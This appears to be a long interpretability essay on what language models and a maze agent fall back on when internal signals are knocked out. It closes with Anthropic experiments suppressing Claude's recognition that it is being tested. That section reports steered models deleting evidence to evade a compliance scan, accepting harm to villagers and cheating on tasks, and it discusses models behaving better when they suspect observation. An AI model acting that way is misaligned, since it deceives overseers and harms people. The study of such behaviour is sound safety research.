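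A separate experiment supports the claim that concept heads, which remain after the token heads are removed, carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had transferred the meaning without the language.

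The other examples are more mixed. Given a short Python loop that collects every second element of a list, the damaged Llama-3-8B rewrote it as an equivalent one-line list comprehension. None of the other three models wrote equivalent code. Llama-2-7B also wrote a list comprehension, but its condition used an undefined variable. OLMo-2-7B's paraphrase of Nabokov garbled the remark about pleasure, and Pythia-6.9B added that the comments were "in general, true".

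When the researchers asked for a copy of a vocabulary list, the same knockout had a different effect on each model:

- Llama-2-7B wrote example sentences for the words. For "visage", it wrote a sentence about a face.
- Llama-3-8B copied the words but left out the numbering.
- OLMo-2-7B listed pairs of languages, such as "English to French".
- Pythia-6.9B repeated "English-French dictionary".

Llama-2-7B still copied English words well in the accuracy tests, but there the prompt already contained nine of the ten answers, so the format was obvious. Here the model had to start the second list itself. Whether it copies or writes sentences seems to depend on how much of the format it can recover, as well as on the meaning of the words.

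Feucht and colleagues removed 32 heads because at that number the paraphrasing is visible and the models still do some copying. Pythia-6.9B copied the Nabokov sentence much more faithfully with 16 removed. The examples show that paraphrase is possible but not how often it occurs, and the models generated them by sampling, so another run could produce different wording. A stronger test would compare many copies from the damaged models with what an intact model writes when given only the sentence's meaning, for instance through a translation.

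### Returning to ordinary addition

Fallback answers are easier to score in arithmetic. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. After 16 examples, the model gave the expected wrong answer to 86 percent of new sums. They traced the extra 1 to six attention heads that work much like induction heads but copy an operation instead of a token.

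They then replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs from a matching prompt in which all the sums were correct. The model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The model certainly learned ordinary addition, and Ye and colleagues think its earlier layers compute the ordinary sum before the six heads add 1.

However, the replacement came from a prompt full of correct sums, so it may have inserted evidence for ordinary addition as well as removing the extra 1. Inserting such evidence would be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Another experiment makes deletion the more likely explanation. The researchers added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a digit. Together, the outputs shifted the prediction to the next digit up. The heads must therefore carry the increment, and removing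 it would be enough to leave the ordinary sum. Mean ablation with averages from unrelated text could confirm this.

### Searching a long text

Copying also matters when a model answers questions about a document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They counted a head as copying a token if it attended most strongly to that token in the needle just as the model wrote it:

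retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

They averaged this over about 600 tests per model and called heads that scored above 0.1 *retrieval heads*. These made up about 3 to 6 percent of each model's heads and overlap with induction heads. In a Llama model, the retrieval heads identified in *HeadMem* (2026) averaged 0.195 on a measure of induction, compared with 0.023 for the other heads.

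Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 percent, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues describe three types of error, in which the model reports only part of the needle, copies something irrelevant from the surrounding text, or makes up an answer. As they masked more heads, partial answers appeared first, probably because the weaker heads could still copy some of the words. Invented answers became more common later.

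In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Models with their copying heads removed instead answered with going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Both are sensible answers to the question, so the question must still have influenced the output even though the needle didn't.

Undamaged models sometimes invent answers too. Wu and colleagues found that when this happened, the retrieval heads were effectively idle, attending mainly to the first token of the text, which often serves as an attention sink. Jackson's theory of release lacked this kind of evidence. An idle head isn't exactly equivalent to a masked one, since it still adds a nearly constant vector that masking can remove.

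Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions that don't require a long text. When the model had to answer immediately, masking retrieval heads made little difference, which they attribute to its knowledge from training. When it wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy fell sharply, and it overlooked information in the question. Knowledge from training is a plausible explanation for exam questions about facts, but a less convincing one for the GSM8K math problems, which a model can't solve without reading the numbers. Accuracy on those problems is usually low without written reasoning, so masking may not have been able to lower it much further.

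### Remembered and invented answers

A model that can't find the answer in a document may give one it learned in training. This answer reflects a partial-information prior, because the model can still use the question after the knockout and answers from that alone. Researchers can check this by asking the intact model the same question without the document.

Invented answers are harder to classify. "Visit the Golden Gate Bridge" may be the model's best guess from a question about San Francisco, but an invented answer could also come from fragments of the document or from disruption caused by the knockout. The needle test can't produce remembered answers, because Wu and colleagues made sure the models didn't already know what the needle said. They could still have checked whether the guesses were priors by asking intact models the question many times without the text and comparing those answers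 with the invented ones.

To detect remembered answers, researchers need a document that contradicts what the model knows. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, used NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a substitute for the real answer. A document might say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The correct response is then "Rome", and a model that answers from memory says "Paris". They set heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to zero and also tested it on questions with unaltered documents and with none:

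| Accuracy (%) | Intact | 10 retrieval heads removed | 10 random | 100 retrieval | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered document) | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| NQ-Open (unaltered document) | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| NQ-Open (no document) | 29.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| TriviaQA (no document) | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

Removing 100 retrieval heads did more harm than removing 100 random heads when there was a document, but less harm when there wasn't, so general damage can't explain the reversal.

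The first two rows give indirect evidence of remembered answers. Removing ten retrieval heads lowered the score by 17.7 points with altered documents but only 5.4 with unaltered ones. A remembered answer is wrong when the document has been altered and usually right when it hasn't, so we would expect this gap if the damaged model often answered from memory. But altered documents may also be harder to use. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that even intact models reason less accurately about documents with fictitious names and facts, at least when the change affects the answer.

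With 100 retrieval heads removed, the model still used the text it was given. It answered 56.6 percent of questions correctly with an unaltered document, about twice its rate without one. Its wrong answers could therefore combine memory with pieces of that text.

One reason may be that Wu and colleagues' score only detects heads that copy a word exactly. A question might instead ask who has been to Paris when the text says that Yuki lives by the Eiffel Tower. A head could then attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the logit of "Yuki". In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for such heads by measuring how much each head's output raises the logit of the correct answer, and how much of that comes from the relevant sentence. They then mean-ablated the queries of the top 50 heads. A head's queries determine where it attends.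 This lowered Qwen3-8B's score on such questions from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method in the same way lowered it to 0.292. Performance on simple arithmetic and questions answered from memory was unaffected.

That knockout also cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents, from 55 to 8 percent. In the *DeCoRe* experiments, the intact Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 7 percent on MuSiQue without documents. The models differ, but the similar scores suggest that this knockout comes closer to removing the documents altogether.

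### Counting three kinds of answer

A direct test has to record which wrong answers the model gives. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) sorts answers to altered documents into the original, the substitute and anything else. It defines the memorization ratio as

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio can mislead after a knockout because it ignores the third category. In this invented example, accuracy falls by about as much as it did on NQ-Swap:

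| Answers to 100 questions | Substitute | Original | Other | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Damaged model that falls back on memory | 43 | 37 | 20 | 0.46 |
| Damaged model that invents answers | 43 | 20 | 37 | 0.32 |

The ratio rises in the last row even though the model gives no more remembered answers than before, so researchers need all three counts. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses separate rates for answers from the context, from memory and from neither to study the effects of removing feed-forward layers.

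The choice of questions also matters. The 2021 study kept those that the model answered correctly with the unaltered document, but a model can do that by copying the answer, without having learned the fact. Keeping only questions that it answers correctly with no document would ensure that it has learned the fact. With questions about fictitious people and places, the model has no facts to recall, so it must have invented any specific answer that doesn't come from the text.

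A knockout can also make the model rely less on memory. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies "memory heads" that favour the remembered answer and "in-context heads" that favour the one in the prompt. Turning down a memory head switched more than 80 percent of the remembered answers to the one in the prompt. Switching answers in the other direction was harder. A head's role may depend on the test, however. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

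### Errors like the model's own

A model's fallback output is less likely to be an artifact of the knockout if it contains the same mistakes the model makes naturally. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, looked for this resemblance in paragraph-length answers based on several documents. They scored faithfulness by how well the documents support each sentence. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the score from 80.1 to 35.9, while masking 100 other heads lowered it only to 77.1.

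They sorted unfaithful answers by hand into three types: wholly fabricated, partly supported but filled out with invented material, and contradictory to the documents. Partly supported answers were the most common type in both the damaged and intact models, followed by fabricated answers. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the sample of natural errors contained only 50 answers and the categories are so broad that two models could match on all three while making up quite different things.

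Similar errors can also have different causes. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that the heads responsible for hallucinations differ from those that enable correct retrieval. It questions conclusions based only on generated text and recommends comparing a model's scores for a fixed set of possible answers.

Huang and colleagues used the damaged model's answers as examples of what to avoid when they trained a new version. Each of their two models improved more when trained on errors from its own damaged version than on errors from the other's, so the errors seem partly specific to the model. Examples from a model with 150 masked heads were less useful than those from one with 100, perhaps because the text was less coherent.

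*DeCoRe* uses the fallback output more directly, without further training. At each step, Gema and colleagues run both the intact model and the version without retrieval heads, and score each possible next token as

(1 + α) × log P_intact(token) − α × log P_damaged(token)

This penalises tokens to which the damaged model assigns high probability. In the main version, α is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the penalty is larger when the intact model is uncertain. Accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 60.6 to 66.1 percent, which suggests that the damaged model's errors have something in common with the intact model's.

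Context-aware decoding, an existing method, makes the same kind of comparison with an intact model that doesn't receive the document. It raised accuracy to 74.2 percent. Part of the difference may come from how strongly each method applies the penalty. But the result also fits the evidence that a model without its retrieval heads can still use some of the document, which would make it a poorer guide to what the intact model outputs from memory.

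## Trained defaults in Claude and in a maze-solving agent

Chat models often decline to answer when they can't find an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, declining appears to be a trained default. A separate signal suppresses this default when Claude recognises the subject of a question. Similarly, a network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes heads for the top-right corner unless it detects cheese elsewhere. In both systems, removing the signal that overrides the default should expose it. The maze agent's training was simple and is public, so researchers can check its fallback against what it learned.

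### How Claude declines to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what determines whether Claude answers. They trained a second model to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, each active on only some inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. Because the graph describes the second model, they tested the graph's predictions by changing the same features in Claude itself.

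They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Claude doesn't recognise the name, and it apologised that it couldn't find a record of him. Three groups of features explain most of this in the graph:

- "Can't answer" features push Claude towards a refusal. Features that respond to almost any chat-formatted prompt activate them.
- "Unknown name" features also activate the "can't answer" group. They respond to first names in general and to the pieces of Batkin's name.
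- "Known answer" features are active when a question concerns someone or something Claude probably knows about. They inhibit both of the other groups.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "known answer" features activate. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups fall to 4 and 10 percent of their levels for Batkin, and Claude answers "Basketball".

Without chat formatting, Claude completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues consider this a reasonable guess for a model that has learned to continue text, and say finetuning then taught the chat assistant to avoid such guesses. Claude therefore has two possible fallbacks, one layered on the other much as in Jackson's account of the nervous system. Removing the recognition signal should produce a refusal, and removing the refusal should produce a guess. The refusal also shows that a default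 need not be a base rate, since Claude presumably answers most questions it gets.

### Changing the signals for Jordan and Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues changed one group of features at a time. The strengths in this table are multiples of normal activity, so 0× would switch a group off and −10× pushes it ten times as far in the opposite direction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the first token of the reply:

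| Name | Features changed | Strength | Selected first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of a refusal 99.7%, "None" 0.1%, "Chess" 0.01% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5%, "Hockey" 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | "Chess" 88%, "Soccer" 2%, start of a refusal 1% |
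| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | "Basketball" 99%, "Football" 0.4% |

The results for Batkin fit the circuit well. All three changes replaced the refusal with a guess, and chess was the most likely guess each time. Chess was already the highest-ranked sport in the unedited model, at 0.01 percent, so the changes seem to have uncovered an existing guess, although Lindsey and colleagues describe the choice of sport as seemingly random. The guess probably doesn't reflect a base rate, because people write far more about basketball and football players than about chess players.

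The results for Jordan are weaker evidence that refusal is the default. Suppressing the "known answer" features, the most direct test, didn't produce Claude's usual apology. Instead, Claude gave words that suggest uncertainty, along with "Playoffs". One of the two groups that favour refusal also rose to three times its highest level in the unedited prompts, so Claude was in an unusual state. Activating the "can't answer" features produced refusals, but this shows only that those features cause refusals, not that Claude refuses when the recognition signal is missing. Activating the "unknown name" features had almost no effect at any strength that left the model working.

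Questions about research papers gave a clearer result. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised his name but couldn't recall a paper. The researchers then suppressed these features at strengths up to −10×. When the suppression was strong enough, Claude gave the predicted default response, apologising and saying it couldn't name a specific paper without more context.

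They also ran the test in the other direction with Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors. Claude normally says it lacks reliable information about him. With the "known answer" features at +5×, Claude said Batson had written several papers but still declined to name one. At +15×, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

Claude's default response to a prompt depends on which features are suppressed. Claude normally refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three groups of features in turn, at strengths of −2× or −3×. When they suppressed the features for the danger of mixing the chemicals, Claude wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed the features for harmful requests, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement. When they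 suppressed the features for the chat format, it immediately warned the user not to mix the chemicals. The researchers think that finetuning trained Claude to refuse so consistently that the refusal normally suppresses this warning.

### Whether recognition predates chat training

The recognition signal may be older than the refusal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector into a few directions chosen from thousands, and scored each direction by

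(share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

They searched separately for directions with the opposite pattern. The best directions of both kinds worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. The directions also responded as expected to the titles of 283 songs released after Gemma 2 2B's training data ended. The "unknown" direction was active 53 percent of the time and the "known" direction 6 percent.

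The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no chat training. But when Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the chat model's internal state, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal. In the base model, this signal appears to control whether the model looks up facts. Adding the "unknown" direction made the later attention heads that normally fetch facts about an entity attend less to its name, even when the model knew the entity.

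This is evidence that recognition predates chat training, but not that refusal does. Gemma's developers say they included finetuning data that encouraged refusals to reduce made-up answers. Most likely, pretraining produced the recognition signal and finetuning connected it to a new response.

The signal also tracks familiarity rather than accuracy, as Claude's mistake about Karpathy suggests. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that steering works even when the model's information is wrong. In Arabic, for example, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

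Ferrando and colleagues' most useful experiment for present purposes is a pure removal. If d is the "unknown" direction, written as a row vector of length 1, they changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − (W dᵀ) d

Subtracting the part of each row that lies along d prevents every layer from writing to that direction. Refusals fell sharply in Gemma 2 2B and also fell in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

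However, the result suggests that Gemma works differently from Claude. Removing a signal for *unfamiliar* names made Gemma guess more, so guessing may be its default, which refusal overrides. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. If refusal were the default, removing the "known" direction should make these models decline questions about famous people. That would be a better test than removing the "unknown" direction, because it would remove the signal that supposedly suppresses refusal.

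### An agent that learned to go to the corner

The maze agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In the original experiment, the cheese was always in the upper-right corner during training. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward in training, so nothing forced the agent to learn the intended goal.

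*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. The network takes a picture of the whole maze as input and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right, or stay still. It trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares, and it received a reward of 10 each time it reached the cheese. The researchers also trained versions with the cheese placed at random within a larger region.

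To see which goal the agent had learned, Mini and colleagues ran it in mazes with the cheese outside the training region. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the others it usually headed for the corner, but sometimes went to neither place.

Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner. They were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was farther away, and straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. Since walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to the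 best route, the agent probably responds to how close the cheese looks. The override is therefore weaker on some ordinary inputs, and on those the agent tends to go to the corner.

Agents trained with the cheese in the top-right square or the top-right 2-by-2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region. They apparently had the default without a usable override. Agents trained with a larger region were more likely to learn to follow the cheese.

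### Taking away the cheese signal

About halfway through the network, its internal state consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose largest values track the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' values with those from another maze changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mainly represent the cheese's location, although they also affect the agent in other ways.

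In the first case, the agent often went to where the cheese had been in the other maze. This spoofs the cheese's location, so it doesn't show what the agent does without cheese. When that spoofed location was in the far bottom-right corner, though, the agent usually went to the top right.

To remove the signal, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese while the mouse, which represents the agent, was at its starting square. The difference between the two internal states is the cheese vector:

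cheese vector = state(cheese, start) − state(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted this vector from all 128 channels at every step. At the starting square, the result is

state(cheese, start) − cheese vector = state(no cheese, start)

All later computation depends on this state, so at the start the agent must behave exactly as it would in a maze without cheese. At other squares its behavior matches only approximately, because the cheese may affect the network differently depending on where the mouse is.

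In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right region. In two example mazes, it behaved the same way across the whole maze as it did when the researchers hid the cheese. In a third it did not, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the subtraction does.

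Two further results support that description. A vector from one maze worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it didn't make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. This makes sense if the vector mainly represents the presence of cheese at one location, since adding it again provides no new information.

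The default was harder to remove than the override. Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached higher up. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. This preference may not depend on a separate signal that one subtraction can cancel.

### When a large intervention adds a signal

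A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that they expose a default. Reducing Claude's "can't answer" features from 1× to 0× would be enough to switch them off. Going ten units further, to −10×, pushes Claude in a direction that switching them off would not. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strengths "quite high" compared with the original activity. Such a push could activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, which some researchers call pernicious divergence. The same worry applies when researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

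High strengths don't necessarily mean the researchers added something new. Suppose the "known answer" features they found carry a tenth of Claude's recognition signal, and features they missed carry the rest. Switching the group off would leave nine-tenths of the signal. Cancelling all of it would take a strength of −9×, because −9 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0. This is plausible because the graph for Jordan also shows features specific to Jordan inhibiting the "can't answer" group directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

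But the calculation only works if the missing features and the exaggerated ones affect later layers in the same way. *Goodfire's Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from an interpretability company, notes that pushing a model's state in a straight line works when the concept lies on a straight line in the model's representations. If the concept lies on a curve, a large push can move the state somewhere no ordinary input would.

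Gemma 2 2B's output changed as the steering grew stronger. Ferrando and colleagues asked it where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, it answered "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200 to 400 it said that it lacked the information, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. Above 700 its replies began with stray text, and most changed his surname. The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. A refusal at 200 is better evidence than one at 1,200, where the reply included an apology but began with a meaningless fragment.

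Ferrando and colleagues also tested random directions of the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" direction increased attention to the entity's name significantly more than any of ten random directions, and the "unknown" direction reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the best "unknown" direction beat only one of the ten, so the control doesn't support the claim in every case.

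The objection is much weaker against the maze experiment. The cheese vector has a natural size because it is the difference that the cheese makes at the starting square, and subtracting it once is enough. Mini and colleagues tried other strengths and found no appreciable improvement. They could also compare the result with a maze without cheese. No equivalent comparison is possible for Claude, because nobody can give it Michael Jordan's name without triggering recognition.

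### Which default is better established

The maze agent provides the stronger evidence that a fallback reflects training. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region, so an agent that couldn't see the cheese would do best to go there. One could have predicted this fallback before the experiment, and the agent could have done many other things, such as standing still or wandering. Here the trained default matches a base-rate prior over the cheese's location.

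The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner, so a general tendency to move away from the start would also take it to the top right. Mini and colleagues examined only versions trained with the cheese in a region around the top-right corner. Training with the cheese in a different corner would separate this explanation from the one that attributes the fallback to the cheese's position in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a new version of the task that puts the cheese in the top-left corner, except in an adjustable share of mazes where its position is random. If the fallback comes from training, an agent trained in those mazes should go to the top left when it loses the cheese signal, and the preference should weaken as the share of random positions grows.

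Claude's refusals are almost certainly learned, because Anthropic trained the model to refuse. It is unclear whether Claude refuses by default unless it recognises the subject, or only when it detects an unfamiliar one. The question about Batkin can't settle this, because an unfamiliar name both fails to activate the "known answer" features and activates the "unknown name" features. The main evidence for a default is the graph, in which the chat format alone activates the "can't answer" group.

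The experiment that comes closest to separating these possibilities seems to count against a default. With the "unknown name" features at −20×, Claude guessed chess 88 percent of the time, even though the "known answer" features stayed near their usual low level for Batkin. But −20× goes far beyond switching the features off, and may have actively suppressed the refusal. Setting both groups to 0× would be more informative, because if Claude still declined to answer, the refusal wouldn't depend on detecting an unfamiliar name.

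## Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

Anthropic also changes internal signals to help judge whether its models are safe. A mistake there could do more harm than a mistake about whether Claude declines to answer by default. Developers test a model by putting it in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. If the model can tell that a situation is invented, it may behave well in the test but not in real use. Anthropic has therefore suppressed internal representations linked to *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to see whether the model behaves worse without them.

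Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's behavioural testing as one reason to think its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Finding the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, often said it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to do something harmful. Claude called the situation a test in over 80 percent of them and never took the harmful action.

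To find the representations behind these remarks, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot from post-training with the final model. Several of the features that had become more active on the test scenarios concerned fakery. The researchers chose four, which respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety and the online Rationalist movement. They added six more that they found less systematically, including one for living in a simulation or dream. Another four vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example:

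v = state("The following is a fictional scenario.") − state("The following is a real scenario.")

The researchers suppressed a vector by subtracting a fixed multiple of it at every token. They chose the multiple by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent, and excluded garbled responses.

| Test | Called it a test, unaltered (%) | Harmful actions, unaltered (%) | Harmful actions, one vector suppressed (%) | Harmful actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
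|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9, depending on the vector | about 11 |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

All 14 vectors made Claude mention tests less often in the honeypots, but only some led to harmful actions. Ten random features of the same size reduced the mentions less and led to no harmful actions. If the researchers ran each random feature on all 100 prompts, there were no harmful actions in 1,000 runs, so the 8 or 9 percent from the most effective vectors is very unlikely to be chance. The sabotage result is less secure, because a model with a true rate of 5 percent would show no harmful actions in 50 attempts about 8 percent of the time. The random features are also a matched control only for the other features, because the vectors from contrasting prompts varied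 in size.

In one honeypot, Claude has been sharing a company's private techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to expose this. A maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused. When researchers suppressed a vector for testing, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unaltered model hadn't mentioned a test when it refused, so it may have recognised one without saying so. But the altered model deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves without any intervention. Anthropic suggests that suppressing the vector may have pushed Claude into taking every action the scenario offered, or may have impaired its reasoning.

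Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer audits, where another AI model sets up the scenario and responds to Claude. Suppressing the most effective vectors increased concerning behaviour much more than suppressing random features did. Most of this behaviour was passive, such as going along with harmful instructions. In one audit, Claude managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. The unaltered model wrote that the scenario looked like a test and declined to take part. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, the model kept production going and called the harm to the villagers a "manageable trade-off".

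This fallback resembles a trained default more than the other kinds of prior in the first section, because training rewards models for carrying out the task they are given. But the unaltered model's response doesn't show how it would treat real villagers either, because the model refused to play the role.

Anthropic also looked for the effect without changing the model. In 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, the activity of the four main features predicted whether Claude would misbehave, even among responses that didn't mention a test, but it explained only a small part of the variation. This is better evidence that the features matter in ordinary processing.

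### Results from later models

Anthropic ran similar experiments on several later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing this recognition modestly increased cooperation with misuse, according to the system card passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used only vectors from contrasting prompts. The vectors represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers suppressed them at a strength of one tenth of the typical length of the model's internal state, roughly the highest strength that didn't make it produce strange text. They also improved the control by building its vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station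 and one about a train leaving.

Suppressing the test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits. The largest effect was again on cooperation with misuse. Suppressing the unrelated vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. With Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppression increased deception more than in earlier models.

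In most of these experiments, the altered model still behaved better than its unaltered predecessors. Anthropic finds this reassuring, but the comparison is uneven, since the older models may also have behaved well partly because they recognised some of the tests.

More recent reporting has focused on how often models recognise tests. A judge model found signs that this recognition had influenced a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how this recognition changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

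A simple experiment by another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes a test of the public version of the same model on a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed (57 to 53 percent). This method doesn't require changing the model's internal state. But the task was a honeypot even without the extra line, so 34 percent isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats in real use. The line may also work partly as a hint to behave well.

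### From altered behaviour to real use

The inference from these experiments to real use needs three premises:

1. The suppressed vectors track the model's belief that it is being tested.
2. Suppressing them removes that belief and leaves the model's other dispositions alone.
3. The altered state resembles the model's state in real use.

If all three hold, the altered model's behaviour is a good guide to how the model would treat real users.

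The drop in remarks about tests is some evidence that the vectors track the belief, but a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate internal vectors into written descriptions, and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being evaluated even when its responses didn't mention it. When Anthropic applied this method to Mythos Preview during a conversation about consciousness, the descriptions included "sophisticated manipulation test", although the model's replies took the questions at face value. The same method could help show whether any recognition remains after suppression.

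Incomplete suppression would make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the altered model still recognises the test in a share q of cases and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate m in the others, the rate that researchers observe is

r = (1 − q) × m

If the observed rate is 8 percent and q is one half, the rate among unsuspecting responses would be 16 percent. For the same reason, the absence of harmful actions in the financial crimes test is reassuring only if suppression worked in that test.

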